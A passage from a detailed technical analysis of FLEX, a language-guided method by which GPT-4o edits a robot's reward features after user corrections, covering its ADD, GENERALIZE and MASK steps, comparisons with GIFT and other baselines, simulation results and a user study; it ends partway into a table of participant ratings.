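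The kitchen version of the grid tests is harder to pass by luck. The user says "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and the robot should also avoid a kettle but not a fridge. The stove's description includes "heat_source", "metal", "stationary" and "appliance". Only renaming the feature after "heat_source" would cover the stove and kettle but not the fridge. "Appliance" would cover all three objects, "stationary" would cover the stove and fridge, and "metal" would cover only the stove.

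Whether a feature needs widening depends on more than the wording of the correction. Lee and colleagues use the stove sentence in seven scenarios, and in three of them the right response leaves the stove feature narrow. Two of the seven start with the same features, for the goal, the stove and the fridge, but only one calls for widening. GPT-4o could tell these two scenarios apart only by details of the scene, such as whether it contains a kettle.

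Language models have learned about liquids and broken devices, as Dennler stresses in Chu's announcement, and this knowledge helps GPT-4o identify "electronic" as the property that matters when someone is carrying coffee. But the scene description had already put the laptop and the phone in the same category, so GPT-4o did not have to work out what they have in common. A robot in a real home would need a source for these descriptions, such as its cameras.

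The available properties also limit how closely a feature can match the intent. An MIT CSAIL profile of Bobu gives avoiding coffee spills on a computer or a book as an example of what a robot must get right. A paperback isn't electronic, so `electronic_avoidance` won't protect it, even if GPT-4o correctly identified the intent as keeping coffee off anything it could ruin. A property like "water-sensitive" would fit better, but none of the descriptions contains one. The prompt also forbids combining properties, so the robot would need a separate feature for the book, and the user would probably have to mention it.

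### How widening can weaken a penalty

The arm's sample function averages over matching objects, so widening the laptop feature to include a phone has the same effect as putting a second laptop on the table. An intrusion of 0.45 at the laptop now counts as 0.225, which halves the penalty until the robot relearns the weights.

This can send the arm back over the laptop. In the earlier example with paths A and B, adding a phone under B's detour gives B an intrusion of 0.45 at the phone. A longer path, D, avoids both the laptop and the phone. Length has a weight of −1 throughout.

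| Path | Length | Intrusion at laptop | Intrusion at phone | Reward with laptop feature, weight −2 | Reward with electronics feature, weight −2 | Reward with electronics feature, weight −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0 | −1.9 | −1.45 | −1.9 |
| B | 1.3 | 0 | 0.45 | −1.3 | −1.75 | −2.2 |
| D | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

With the laptop feature, the robot picks B and carries the coffee over the phone. With the wider feature and the old weight, it picks A and carries the coffee over the laptop, the one object the user complained about. It picks D only when the weight is doubled.

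FLEX relearns the weights after editing the features, but this helps only if the demonstrations suit the new feature. If they all come from a table with a laptop and no phone, the feature averages over one object, and a weight of −2 fits them as well as before. The robot keeps that weight and picks path A when someone puts a phone on the table. It would need demonstrations at a table with both devices, where D is the best of the three paths only if the weight is more negative than about −2.2. Even then, the weight would be right only for tables with about two devices.

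Adding up the intrusions would avoid the problem. With a sum, the wider feature makes D the best path at the old weight of −2. GPT-4o writes each function and could use a sum, but the instructions in ADD's naming prompt and the sample code both steer it toward averaging. Averaging probably had little effect in the coffee tests, which had only two devices. On a desk with ten, it would reduce an intrusion of 0.45 at the laptop to 0.045.

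### GIFT and intents inferred from movement

The idea of working out an intent first comes from a method described in *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), which two members of the FLEX team had developed with Fin Amin of North Carolina State University. The method is for a robot that has learned from demonstrations and then encounters objects it has never handled. In the main example, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the robot later has to choose among new objects. The right choice is molding clay, but only because the person is packing art supplies. A program that compares images might choose a dish scrubber because it looks like a paintbrush, and one that compares words might choose a toothbrush.

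GIFT infers this intent from movements instead of a sentence. GPT-4o receives the person's demonstrations and default paths in the same scenes, such as the shortest ones, and suggests three possible motivations in order of likelihood. It then writes a yes-or-no question that describes what the relevant objects have in common, such as "is this a fruit?", and matches each new object to one from the demonstrations or labels it a "distractor". The robot scores a path for the clay as if the clay were the paintbrush, using the same features and weights.

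FLEX instead changes the feature, so one edit covers every later object with the right property, and a programmer can read the resulting code. GIFT needs a new judgment about each object, but it is not limited to a single property from a list. If the intent is to protect things from water damage, GIFT could in principle treat a waterproof speaker as a distractor, while FLEX's electronics feature would include it.

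Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on a simulated arm with four tabletop tasks:

- carrying a mug without bringing liquid near things that water could damage
- sweeping paper items away from a spill
- packing a backpack with either art supplies or reading material
- putting either valuables or electronics into a drawer

The GIFT abstract mentions more than 50 unseen objects, but the description of the experiments gives that number as the total for training and testing. The researchers measured how often the robot's reward picked the path the person would prefer, using many pairs of paths. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two. The researchers also recorded demonstrations on a physical Franka arm for two tasks. Using intents inferred from these, GIFT favored packing the clay and putting an iPhone in the drawer with the valuables.

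One of the competing methods used GPT-4o to match the objects without first stating an intent. It often missed relevant objects, which suggests that stating the intent helps a model apply common sense. This is useful evidence for FLEX, because Lee and colleagues did not test GENERALIZE without the intent prompt. But the mug task, which is closest to FLEX's coffee example, was among the tasks that improved less. Stating the intent seems to matter more when the same objects could be grouped for several reasons, as in the backpack and drawer tasks.

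Amin and colleagues also derive a limit on how far GIFT's matching can distort the reward. K is the similarity of two states under the intent, from 0 to 1. They assume that the rewards of two states differ by at most L × (1 − K), where L is a constant. Adding this up over a path gives:

error ≤ L × sum over time steps of (1 − K)

GIFT's K is always 0 or 1, so the formula gives an error of zero whenever GPT-4o judges two objects equivalent, even if that judgment is wrong.

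GPT-4o's judgments can go wrong because, as Amin and colleagues warn, language models vary unpredictably in how abstract an intent they infer. The researchers' check would miss much of this variation. They measured how similar the wording of each inferred intent was to that of the true one, and found it was closer than a generic sentence such as "the human prefers to move objects". "Keep liquids away from electronics" and "keep liquids away from anything water could damage" would both pass easily, but only the second would protect a book.

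FLEX's property lists may reduce this variation. However GPT-4o describes the laptop, it can choose from only four words, and it is unlikely to choose "rectangular". Longer descriptions, with properties such as "expensive" or "portable", would let a feature match the intent more closely but make the result depend more on GPT-4o's phrasing.

### Features that become too broad

A feature that is too narrow can lead to a spill. One that is too broad mostly causes unwanted detours, but it can also put the laptop at risk because of the averaging. If the electronics on the table also include a calculator, a radio and a remote control, an intrusion of 0.45 at the laptop counts as only about 0.11. A robot with a weight of −2 would then prefer path A, even with nothing under path B.

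Further demonstrations can't narrow the feature. If it covers both the laptop and the calculator, someone who carries coffee around the laptop but straight over the calculator gives the robot conflicting evidence. The robot has only one weight to adjust for both objects, so it will probably learn a value in between, which gives the calculator more protection than the person wants and the laptop too little.

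The user could type "It's only the laptop I'm worried about", but the order of FLEX's steps could keep this correction from working. ADD runs first, and GPT-4o may add nothing because `electronic_avoidance` already covers the laptop. GENERALIZE has no way to narrow that feature. In the MASK step, Lee and colleagues tell GPT-4o to consider whether a feature treats several objects alike when only one of them matters, so it may remove the broad feature. That would leave no feature for the laptop, and the arm could carry coffee over it until the user complained again. ADD would then bring back a laptop feature, which GENERALIZE might immediately widen.

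FLEX could also get this right in one round, but GPT-4o would have to add a laptop feature even though a broader one exists, leave the new feature narrow, and then remove the broader one. This is possible because the prompts for all three steps include the user's sentence, but Lee and colleagues do not include a sequence that tests it.

Another option is to keep the broad feature and add an exception, which a weighted sum can express. With a laptop and a calculator on the table, the electronics feature could have a weight of −4 and a separate calculator feature a weight of +2. A path with an intrusion of 0.45 at the calculator then loses 0.9 on the electronics feature and gains 0.9 on the calculator feature, so the calculator no longer matters. But if someone adds a third device elsewhere on the table, the electronics feature's average falls from 0.225 to 0.15 and the loss falls to 0.6. The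 path now gains 0.3 for passing over the calculator, so the arm might detour to pass over it. FLEX is also unlikely to keep the exception, because MASK is meant to remove features for objects the user doesn't care about.

### Personal and unusual preferences

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that common sense "breaks down" for personal or counterintuitive preferences. This seems to conflict with Bobu's argument in Infobae that every home is different and that FLEX can learn what matters to its owner from a sentence or two.

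Bobu's point holds for the objects a user names. If someone wants coffee kept away from a wooden bowl, ADD can create a feature for that, however odd the request, and demonstrations can show how much it matters. For objects the user did not name, GENERALIZE relies on what people usually want. If two households with the same table type the same sentence about a laptop, they will probably get the same electronics feature, even if one is worried only about that laptop.

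A user can help by giving a reason. "Don't spill on the bowl" leaves out why the bowl matters, so GPT-4o might leave the feature as it is, or widen it to "dishware" and keep the coffee away from saucers too. "Don't spill on the bowl, the wood stains" points clearly to "wooden", which GPT-4o could naturally use when it answers the intent prompt. A reason helps only if the object's description includes a suitable property. If the bowl matters because it belonged to the user's grandmother, nothing in its description would connect it with other heirlooms, and the user would have to name each one.

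The experiments do not show how well FLEX handles such differences, because they used widely shared preferences that the researchers had fixed in advance. Testing Bobu's claim would require people who use the same words but want different things.

GIFT's backpack and drawer tasks come closer, because each has two possible intents and only the demonstrations show which one the person means. FLEX also has demonstrations but uses them only for the weights. Giving them to GPT-4o as well when it states the intent might help it detect that a particular user never minds the robot carrying coffee over the calculator. Hwang and colleagues have already used demonstrations successfully to interpret vague instructions, which suggests that this could work.

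## Removing features that do not matter

ADD and GENERALIZE never make the robot's feature list shorter, so a feature for a bowl that nobody cares about is still there after both steps have run. MASK, the last step, removes such features. Lee and colleagues define it as an edit that can only take features away:

MASK(ℓ, Φ) = Φ′, where Φ′ ⊆ Φ

The symbol ⊆ means that every feature in the new set was already in the old one.

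### One prompt for each feature

FLEX sends GPT-4o a separate prompt for each feature on the list, with the same background information as in the earlier steps. GPT-4o replies 1 if the feature belongs to the smallest set the robot needs to calculate its reward, and 0 otherwise. FLEX removes the features that get a 0. Lee and colleagues found that separate prompts gave more consistent results than one prompt for the whole list.

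The smallest set can include a feature unrelated to the user's sentence. In the kitchen tests, "Don't burn yourself on the stove" does not mention the place the robot has to reach. MASK should still keep the goal feature, because reaching the goal is the task, and remove only the fridge feature.

Asking GPT-4o about each feature in a separate prompt can fail when two features are duplicates. Suppose the list contains both `laptop_avoidance` and `distance_to_laptop`, with identical code. The robot needs one of them, but GPT-4o could label each one unnecessary because the other is on the list, and the robot would then lose both.

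In the prompt, Lee and colleagues also tell GPT-4o to reason step by step but to reply with a single integer and no explanation. GPT-4o can reason step by step only by writing out the steps in its reply, so the second instruction probably prevents it from following the first.

### What happens to the cup's tilt

For the paper's sample correction, "Ignore what I said about the bowl, just avoid the laptop", MASK uses three prompts, one each for the bowl, the cup's orientation and the laptop. The correction clearly implies 0 for the bowl and 1 for the laptop. It does not mention the cup's orientation, and Lee and colleagues do not report GPT-4o's answer for that prompt.

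The right answer is almost certainly 1. The task is to move a full cup, and the user has already typed "Don't swing the coffee so much." In the new sentence, the user takes back only the request about the bowl. GPT-4o's prompt includes all of this.

But the wording of the prompt could push it towards 0. "Just avoid the laptop" can mean that nothing else matters. Lee and colleagues also include an example where the instruction is to go to a book and the features are the distances to a book, a table and a chair. Only the book feature belongs to the smallest set, because it refers to the object in the instruction. If GPT-4o followed that pattern closely, it would drop the orientation feature.

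The same pattern could work against GENERALIZE. After that step turns `laptop_avoidance` into `electronic_avoidance`, the feature no longer refers specifically to the object the user named. The MASK prompt does not include the intent GPT-4o wrote down earlier, so GPT-4o has to infer again why a sentence about a laptop makes other electronics relevant. FLEX's high scores on the grid suggest that it usually succeeds.

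Removing the orientation feature would change how the arm moves. Suppose the arm has two paths around the laptop, one of length 1.5 that keeps the cup upright and one of length 1.3 that tilts it by 30 degrees for five time steps, giving an orientation value of about 0.67. If length and orientation both have a weight of −1, the upright path has the higher reward, −1.5 against −1.97. Without the orientation feature, the rewards are −1.5 and −1.3, so the arm takes the shorter path and spills the coffee.

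If GPT-4o wrongly removes a feature, demonstrations cannot repair the mistake, because the robot no longer has a weight for that feature to adjust. The user has to notice the tilting cup and complain again, and ADD has to write the feature from scratch. Enough varied demonstrations can correct for a feature that GPT-4o wrongly keeps, by bringing its weight close to zero.

After each new correction, GPT-4o also judges again whether each feature matters. MASK erred in only 4 of 105 trials on the grid, but small risks add up over months of use. If GPT-4o wrongly dropped a needed feature once in every hundred judgments, and the errors were independent, the feature would have about an 82% chance of remaining after twenty corrections.

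### Irrelevant or out of sight

News reports disagree about how this step works. Infobae, OKDIARIO and the Polish GeekWeek article *Roboty zyskują intuicję dzięki AI. Nie trzeba im już wszystkiego tłumaczyć* say a standard computer vision system performs it. Infobae and OKDIARIO cite MIT's announcement, so the description probably comes from there.

Two other accounts do not mention vision. WATTBA's *Robot leidt uit één correctie af wat je eigenlijk bedoelt* (2026), a Dutch article that lists the announcement and the paper as sources, describes the step as dropping rules that no longer matter. Bild's *Teaching Robots What Really Matters* also describes it as a test of relevance and says a language model interprets the correction.

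A vision check for missing objects would keep the bowl feature as long as the bowl was on the table, even after the user asked the robot to ignore it. It would also delete the laptop feature whenever someone carried the laptop to another room, and the user would have to repeat the warning when the laptop came back.

In the experiments, GPT-4o decides which features do not matter from the written scene description. The simulated arm does not use a camera in this process, and Lee and colleagues leave connecting corrections with inputs other than text to future work. Cameras were also only planned for Masked IRL, the related method from Bobu's group, according to Aletihad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يساعد الروبوتات على فهم تعليمات مبهمة*.

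The two descriptions could still overlap on a real robot, where a camera would probably produce the list of objects. If the laptop disappeared from that list, GPT-4o might classify the laptop's feature as no longer needed. The camera would supply the information, but the language model would still determine whether the feature was needed.

### Why removal differs from a weight of zero

A feature with a weight of zero adds nothing to the reward, so it might seem unnecessary to remove it. The masked reward looks like this:

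R(τ) = sum over features of mᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(τ)

Here mᵢ is the 1 or 0 for feature i, θᵢ is its weight, and φᵢ(τ) is its value for the trajectory. Setting mᵢ to zero has the same effect on the robot's next planned path as setting θᵢ to zero.

The difference appears when the robot relearns its weights, because a weight of zero is only the current estimate and the next demonstration can change it. In the earlier example with the bowl beside the detour, path B has a bowl closeness of 0.3 and path A has 0. With weights of −1 for length, −2 for laptop intrusion and 0 for the bowl, the robot's model gives the person a 0.65 probability of choosing B, so the expected bowl closeness is about 0.19.

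Now the person demonstrates B, which has a bowl closeness of 0.3, or 0.11 more than expected. Under the model FLEX uses, fitting raises a feature's weight when the demonstrations have more of that feature than expected. The bowl's weight therefore starts to rise from zero, even though the person was only avoiding the laptop. Occasional choices of path A would cancel this out over many demonstrations, but may not over two or three. Removing the bowl feature prevents this, because the bowl then has no weight to learn.

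However, a feature with zero weight is easier to bring back than a masked one. If the user's tastes change, new demonstrations can raise the weight again without the user typing anything, whereas a masked feature returns only if the user types something that leads ADD to create it. This matters when a request is temporary, because FLEX has no way to set a feature aside and restore it later. In the paper's coffee sequence, for example, the user types, "Wait, ignore the bowl now," which could mean for the moment or permanently.

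Earlier methods masked irrelevant features before or during learning from demonstrations. Lee and colleagues cite *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024), by Peng, Sucholutsky and five co-authors, as an example. There, a language model reads a description of the task and hides the irrelevant parts of the scene before the robot learns to imitate demonstrations.

Masked IRL is closer to FLEX in date and authorship. It clarifies vague requests, for example by turning "stay close" into "stay close to the surface of the table" (Shipps, 2026, *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*). It also masks details such as a person happening to lean on the table while demonstrating (VietNamNet, *Mô hình ngôn ngữ lớn giúp robot hiểu những chỉ dẫn*). VietNamNet reports that the method identified unstated preferences up to 15% more accurately than earlier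 methods.

The mask in Masked IRL is also a row of ones and zeros, but it applies to the raw numbers that describe the scene, while FLEX's mask applies to named features such as `distance_to_bowl`. A 0 in Masked IRL only adds a penalty during training. If the language model wrongly marks a number as irrelevant, strong evidence in the demonstrations could in principle outweigh that penalty, whereas in FLEX no amount of evidence from demonstrations can override a 0.

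### Why MASK comes last

ADD comes first so that the other two steps can process any new feature, and MASK comes last so that GPT-4o evaluates each feature in its final form. Lee and colleagues argue that any other order would need repeated passes to reach a consistent list, but they do not report testing this.

The kitchen scenario that needs all three edits shows what can go wrong. The robot starts with features for the goal and the fridge, and the user says, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The robot should end up with the goal and heat sources. If GPT-4o makes no mistakes, three possible orders give these results:

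| Order | After one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADD, GENERALIZE, MASK | goal, fridge, stove | goal, fridge, heat source | goal, heat source |
| GENERALIZE, ADD, MASK | goal, fridge | goal, fridge, stove | goal, stove |
| MASK, ADD, GENERALIZE | goal | goal, stove | goal, heat source |

When GENERALIZE runs before ADD, there is no stove feature to widen yet, so the kettle stays unprotected until another pass. This order has an advantage when a suitable feature already exists. If the list contains a laptop feature and the user types "Don't spill on my phone too", GENERALIZE could widen the laptop feature to electronics, and ADD would then have nothing to add. FLEX's own order is likely to create an unnecessary phone feature.

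Starting with MASK works in the kitchen example, so the claim about repeated passes does not hold in every case. Running MASK last lets it correct mistakes from the other steps. If ADD creates a feature for an irrelevant object, MASK can remove it in the same round. If MASK ran first, that feature would affect the robot's movements until the next correction.

### How many prompts a correction takes

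The number of calls to GPT-4o depends on the edits and on the length of the list. In the kitchen example, FLEX needs eight:

| Step | Purpose of the prompts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | Name the stove feature, then write its code | 2 |
| GENERALIZE | State the intent, rename the features, then write code for heat sources | 3 |
| MASK | Judge the goal, the fridge and the heat sources | 3 |

If GENERALIZE ran first and FLEX had to make a second pass to widen the stove feature, the total would be 13.

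Removing features means later corrections take fewer prompts, because a correction that adds and widens nothing takes three prompts plus one for each feature on the list. The sentence about ignoring the bowl takes six, or seven if GENERALIZE also widens the laptop feature. With 40 features, even a correction that changed nothing would take 43.

The reported time of about five seconds comes from press accounts, and WATTBA attributes it to MIT, but the paper gives no running time. Eight calls in a row would leave about 0.6 seconds for each, although two of them have to produce a whole function. FLEX could save time by sending all the MASK prompts at once, because none depends on another's answer. It is unclear whether the five seconds include relearning the weights and planning the new path.

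Five seconds is a short wait between two movements, which is when the person writes the correction in the paper's model. But if the cup is already on its way to the laptop, an arm that keeps moving while FLEX edits the list could spill the coffee before the new path is ready, so a robot in a home would still need a quick way to stop.

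## How well it worked in simulation and with people

Lee and colleagues first tested FLEX on a small grid, with one correction per test. They then moved to a simulated arm that received five corrections in a row, and finally to twelve volunteers who typed corrections in their own words. Apart from the volunteers' ratings and some error counts, the results in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* all use the same score, the normalized reward:

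normalized reward = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst)

To calculate it, the researchers first choose the true features and weights, which represent what the user wants. The robot has no access to these, so it learns weights for its own list of features and plans a path. R is that path's reward under the true features and weights. R_best and R_worst are the true rewards of the best and worst possible paths, so the best path scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

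A robot can score about 0.9 and still carry coffee over a laptop. In the earlier example, path B goes around the laptop and has a reward of −1.3, while path A cuts over the corner and has a reward of −1.9. Suppose the worst possible path lingers over the laptop, with a length of 1.5 and an intrusion of 2.4. Its reward is −6.3, so path A scores (−1.9 + 6.3) / (−1.3 + 6.3) = 0.88. A count of how often the robot passed over something it should have avoided would be easier to interpret, but Lee and colleagues do not give one.

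A grid score of around 0.6 may mean that a method learned almost nothing. Peng and colleagues used the same kind of score for ALGAE, and random paths on their 5-by-5 grids scored between 0.53 and 0.62. The comparison is rough because Lee and colleagues used larger grids and do not report a score for random paths.

### Three rival ways to edit the list

The researchers compared FLEX with three other methods, all using GPT-4o and all learning their weights from demonstrations:

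- **ALGAE** only adds features.
- **MFE**, short for Mask-From-Exhaustive, only removes them. GPT-4o first lists everything in the scene that could be a feature, without seeing the task or the correction. It then judges each feature with a prompt equivalent to the one in FLEX's MASK step.
- **USF**, short for Unscaffolded, asks GPT-4o for a whole new feature list in a single prompt.

USF is the most informative comparison because it lets GPT-4o add, widen and remove features in one reply. If that worked as well as FLEX, there would be little reason to split the job into steps. ALGAE has no way to remove a feature and MFE has no step for widening one, so each is bound to struggle with some faults.

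MFE and USF also write the features' code with a prompt equivalent to FLEX's, so when they score lower, the likely cause is the choice of features rather than worse programming.

### One correction on a grid

The grid tests use two worlds of 9 by 9 squares. In KitchenWorld, the robot has to reach a goal while avoiding a stove and a kettle. The fridge is a distractor, an object with no bearing on what the user wants. In LavaLand, the robot has to avoid lava and a swamp, and the distractor is a meadow.

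In the paper's sample kitchen, the robot starts in one corner and the goal is in the opposite one. The stove and the fridge are in the other two corners, and the kettle is in the middle. Each path has 17 positions, just enough for the shortest route if the robot moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically. There are 12,870 such routes, so the robot can avoid the stove without going any farther. But if it avoids only the stove, it may pass right over the kettle. A robot that avoids all heat sources will tend to pass on the fridge's side, unless it also has an unnecessary feature that keeps it away from the fridge.

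Lee and colleagues built seven scenarios, one for each combination of FLEX's three steps. In each scenario, a method receives a faulty feature list and one correction, edits the list, and then learns the weights from simulated expert demonstrations. The researchers repeated the tests with five random seeds, which set the positions of the start, the goal and the objects. The table describes the kitchen version of each scenario, in which the correction is always "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and gives the average scores.

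| Edits needed | Starting features | Correct features | FLEX | ALGAE | MFE | USF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | goal | goal, stove | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | goal, stove | goal, heat source | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | goal, stove, fridge | goal, stove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | goal, fridge | goal, fridge, heat source | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
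| Add and mask | goal, fridge | goal, stove | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | goal, stove, fridge | goal, heat source | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | goal, fridge | goal, heat source | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

FLEX had the highest score in all seven scenarios, though it tied with ALGAE in the first and MFE in the third. Its average score was 0.99, compared with 0.80 for USF, 0.76 for MFE and 0.75 for ALGAE.

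FLEX scored lowest, 0.91, when the list needed only widening. Several runs probably fell somewhat short, because Lee and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of how uncertain an average is) of only 0.03. If one run had failed and the rest had been perfect, the standard error would have been 0.09, as large as the shortfall itself. It is unclear why FLEX did worse here than in the three scenarios that combined widening with other edits.

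The table's strongest evidence is for the need to widen features. No rival scored above 0.83 in the four scenarios that required it, while at least one rival scored 0.99 or 1.00 in each of the other three.

The evidence that removing features helps is weaker. ALGAE cannot remove the fridge feature, yet it scored 0.95 when removal was the only edit needed, presumably because the demonstrations gave that feature a weight close to zero. When the list also lacked the stove, ALGAE could in principle have added a stove feature and learned to ignore the fridge, but it scored only 0.59. Lee and colleagues do not say whether it failed to add the stove or learned a bad weight for the fridge.

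MFE's score of 0.43 in the same scenario is just as puzzling. Its exhaustive list should already contain the stove, so it only needs to remove the fridge. The mask scenario also required only a removal, and MFE scored 1.00 there. The researchers' general explanation is that methods with a single kind of edit do worse in scenarios that need another kind, but that does not explain this result.

The scenarios also favor FLEX by design, because each fault corresponds to a step in FLEX, and ALGAE and MFE each lack some of those steps. The scenarios are a reasonable test of whether FLEX can repair the faults it was built for. But the results weight all seven equally, and nobody knows how often each fault would occur in a home. If most faulty lists were only missing a feature, ALGAE would do about as well as FLEX.

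Lee and colleagues do not report removing one step from FLEX at a time while leaving everything else unchanged, which would directly test whether all three steps are necessary. ALGAE lacks GENERALIZE and MASK, but it also differs from FLEX in having its own prompts and looking for missing features in demonstrations.

### What USF was asked to do

USF's scores ranged from 0.64, when the list lacked only a stove feature, to 0.99, when it also had an unneeded fridge feature. Lee and colleagues conclude that without separate steps, it is hard to predict which edits GPT-4o will get right.

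The prompt in the paper's appendix suggests another explanation. According to the main text, USF receives the current feature list and a demonstration, but the prompt includes only the scene, the task, and the earlier and latest corrections. If the researchers used this prompt, GPT-4o lacked the information needed to determine which edits the list required.

Three of the scenarios have the same correction and the same correct list, the goal and the stove. With this prompt, GPT-4o's input would differ only in the scene. USF scored 0.64, 0.90 and 0.99 on them, so the kind of edit would explain little of the variation, which would have to come from the scenes, the demonstrations or chance.

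The prompt also leaves out two instructions that help FLEX, to keep the list small and to use wider features. Its example feature, the distance from the agent to "object X", might lead GPT-4o to write a separate feature for each object.

USF therefore differs from FLEX in two ways. It uses one prompt to choose the features, and it gives GPT-4o less guidance. The scores don't separate the effects of these differences. A fairer comparison would put the current list and all of FLEX's instructions into a single prompt. That version might still do worse, because a language model can lose track of a long set of instructions, but this would be evidence that the separate steps themselves help.

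### How often each step made a mistake

Lee and colleagues also tested each step on its own. They used 15 new seeds for each of the seven scenarios, for a total of 105 trials per step. Needless, missing and wrong edits all counted as errors.

| Step | Errors in 105 trials | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | 9 | 8.6% |
| GENERALIZE | 6 | 5.7% |
| MASK | 4 | 3.8% |

If the errors were independent, all three steps would be right for about 83% of corrections (0.914 × 0.943 × 0.962), and roughly one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit.

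The errors are probably not fully independent, because all three steps use the same sentence and scene description, so a confusing scene could cause several mistakes at once. That would concentrate the errors in fewer corrections. All three steps would be right 91% of the time if every GENERALIZE and MASK error coincided with an ADD error, and 82% of the time if no two errors coincided.

Even 91% looks low compared with an average reward of 0.99. At 83%, if FLEX scored 1 whenever its edits were all correct, it would have to average about 0.92 the rest of the time. That is possible because a wrong edit often has little effect on the path. A needless feature may get a weight near zero, or MASK may remove it. A feature can also be wrong without making a difference in a particular scene. If a kitchen has a stove but no kettle, a feature for heat sources gives the same numbers as one for the stove.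 A robot that ignores the kettle may also happen to take a route that avoids it.

So the reward scores reflect how the robot moved in the test scenes more than whether its list was right. The error rates are a better measure of the list's accuracy, and they matter more for a robot that will keep the same list when the objects change.

The error rates also have problems. Each step received the scenario's starting list, but in the full procedure GENERALIZE works on a list that ADD has already edited. Only two of the seven scenarios, or 30 trials, start with a stove feature that needs widening. Lee and colleagues do not break the errors down by scenario, but if all six GENERALIZE errors occurred in those 30 trials, the step failed in 20% of the trials in which it had something to widen.

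Two of the listed scenarios also seem inconsistent with each other. The one that needs adding and generalizing starts with the same features and correction as the one that needs all three edits, but MASK should keep the fridge feature in the first and remove it in the second. If the scenes were alike too, GPT-4o would probably give the same answer in both, and MASK would be wrong in about 15 of those 30 trials. But MASK made only four errors in total, so either the scenes differed in a way the appendix does not describe, or the appendix contains a misprint. The contradiction would disappear if the first scenario started with only the goal.

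Asking GPT-4o the same question several times could reduce such errors. Amin and colleagues did this in their tests of GIFT, running each object matching ten times and keeping the most common answer. If FLEX asked three times at each step and took the majority answer, all three steps would be right about 97% of the time, assuming repeated answers erred independently. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a misleading scene description can produce the same mistake every time. Asking three times would also triple the number of prompts.

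### Five corrections in a row

A household robot would have to learn from many corrections, each acting on the list that the last one left behind. Lee and colleagues tested this with a simulated Franka arm and three tasks:

| Task | Objects to avoid | Distractor object |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a full cup of coffee | laptop, phone | wooden bowl |
| Carry a lit candle | box of tissues, roll of paper towels | fork |
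| Carry a bowling ball | wineglass, ceramic plate | napkin |

Each task has five stages. At each stage the objects change, the arm moves, and the robot receives a correction that the researchers wrote in advance. This is the coffee sequence:

| Stage | Scene | Correction | Intended edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is only a bowl | "Go near the bowl." | Add the bowl |
| 2 | A laptop appears | "Don't spill on my laptop." | Add the laptop |
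| 3 | The bowl overlaps the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now." | Remove the bowl |
| 4 | A phone overlaps the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop." | None |
| 5 | Only the phone is left | "Don't spill on my phone too." | Widen the laptop feature to electronics |

The user is wrong to think at stage 1 that the bowl matters, and the needless feature does no visible harm until stage 3.

The sample scene description in the appendix shows why correct behavior hides the lack of a phone feature at stage 4. It gives the laptop and the phone identical coordinates, so every path is exactly as close to one as to the other:

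φ_laptop(τ) = φ_phone(τ) for every trajectory τ

In that scene, a list with a laptop, phone or electronics feature gives the same rewards, so the robot would choose the same path and get the same score with any of the three lists. More demonstrations with the two devices in the same place could not reveal the error either.

Scoring each list only on the stage where the robot learned it would miss this too. Lee and colleagues therefore scored the list from each stage on all five stages, which makes 25 combinations for each method. Scores on earlier stages show whether the robot has forgotten something, and those on later stages show whether it can handle a scene it has not yet seen. A list with only a laptop feature should do well on stage 4 and badly on stage 5.

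The researchers present these results as graphs averaged over the three tasks, without exact scores. FLEX learned what the user wanted after one or two corrections, and its scores stayed high on all five stages as it received more. ALGAE, MFE and USF needed more corrections, and their scores later fell. Lee and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features that built up, earlier features that stayed too narrow, and lists that suited only the stage where the robot learned them.

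FLEX's quick start does not quite match the researchers' account of the coffee sequence, in which the robot learns about electronics only from the fifth correction. To do well on stage 5 after two corrections, FLEX must usually have widened the laptop feature as soon as the user mentioned the laptop. The remaining corrections then mostly tested whether FLEX would keep a good list of features unchanged, which is still useful because MASK could wrongly remove a good feature at each correction.

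Lee and colleagues describe the sequence as realistic for long-term use, but five corrections would cover perhaps a few days in a home. Each scene also has at most two objects to avoid and one to ignore. They designed the sequences so that every FLEX step becomes necessary at some point, which puts ALGAE and MFE at the same disadvantage as on the grid. USF can make any edit, so its decline is more informative. But if USF used the prompt in the appendix, it rebuilt the list from scratch after every correction, with only the record of earlier corrections to show what the list had contained.

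### Twelve people type their own corrections

For the user study, Lee and colleagues recruited 12 people from a university pool, six women and six men. Five said they had little or no experience with robots. The researchers paid each participant $25 for a one-hour session, which began with a tutorial of about ten minutes that included two practice corrections on a different task.

Each person then used FLEX, ALGAE and MFE, one on each of the three arm tasks. The researchers paired methods with tasks at random and varied the order, so that practice or tiredness would not favor one method. The questionnaire called the methods Algorithms 1, 2 and 3.

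At every stage, the volunteers watched simulations of the robot's current movement and of the best path under a preference the researchers had fixed in advance, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. They could switch between top, side and front views. They then typed a correction meant to bring the robot's movement closer to the best path. The robot updated its reward immediately, so its next movement reflected everything the person had typed so far. With five stages for each method, the study produced up to 180 corrections.

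The volunteers' corrections were more realistic than ones written by researchers, but probably more precise than those people would give at home. The volunteers could see the right path and describe how the robot's movement differed from it, while people at home would have only a rough idea of the path they wanted.

After each set of five stages, the volunteers rated their agreement with statements about the method on a scale from 1 to 7. For each aspect, the researchers compared each person's ratings of FLEX and the other method. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were really equal, and researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-values here are corrected for the higher chance of a fluke when making several comparisons.

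| Aspect | FLEX against ALGAE | FLEX against MFE |
|---|---|---|
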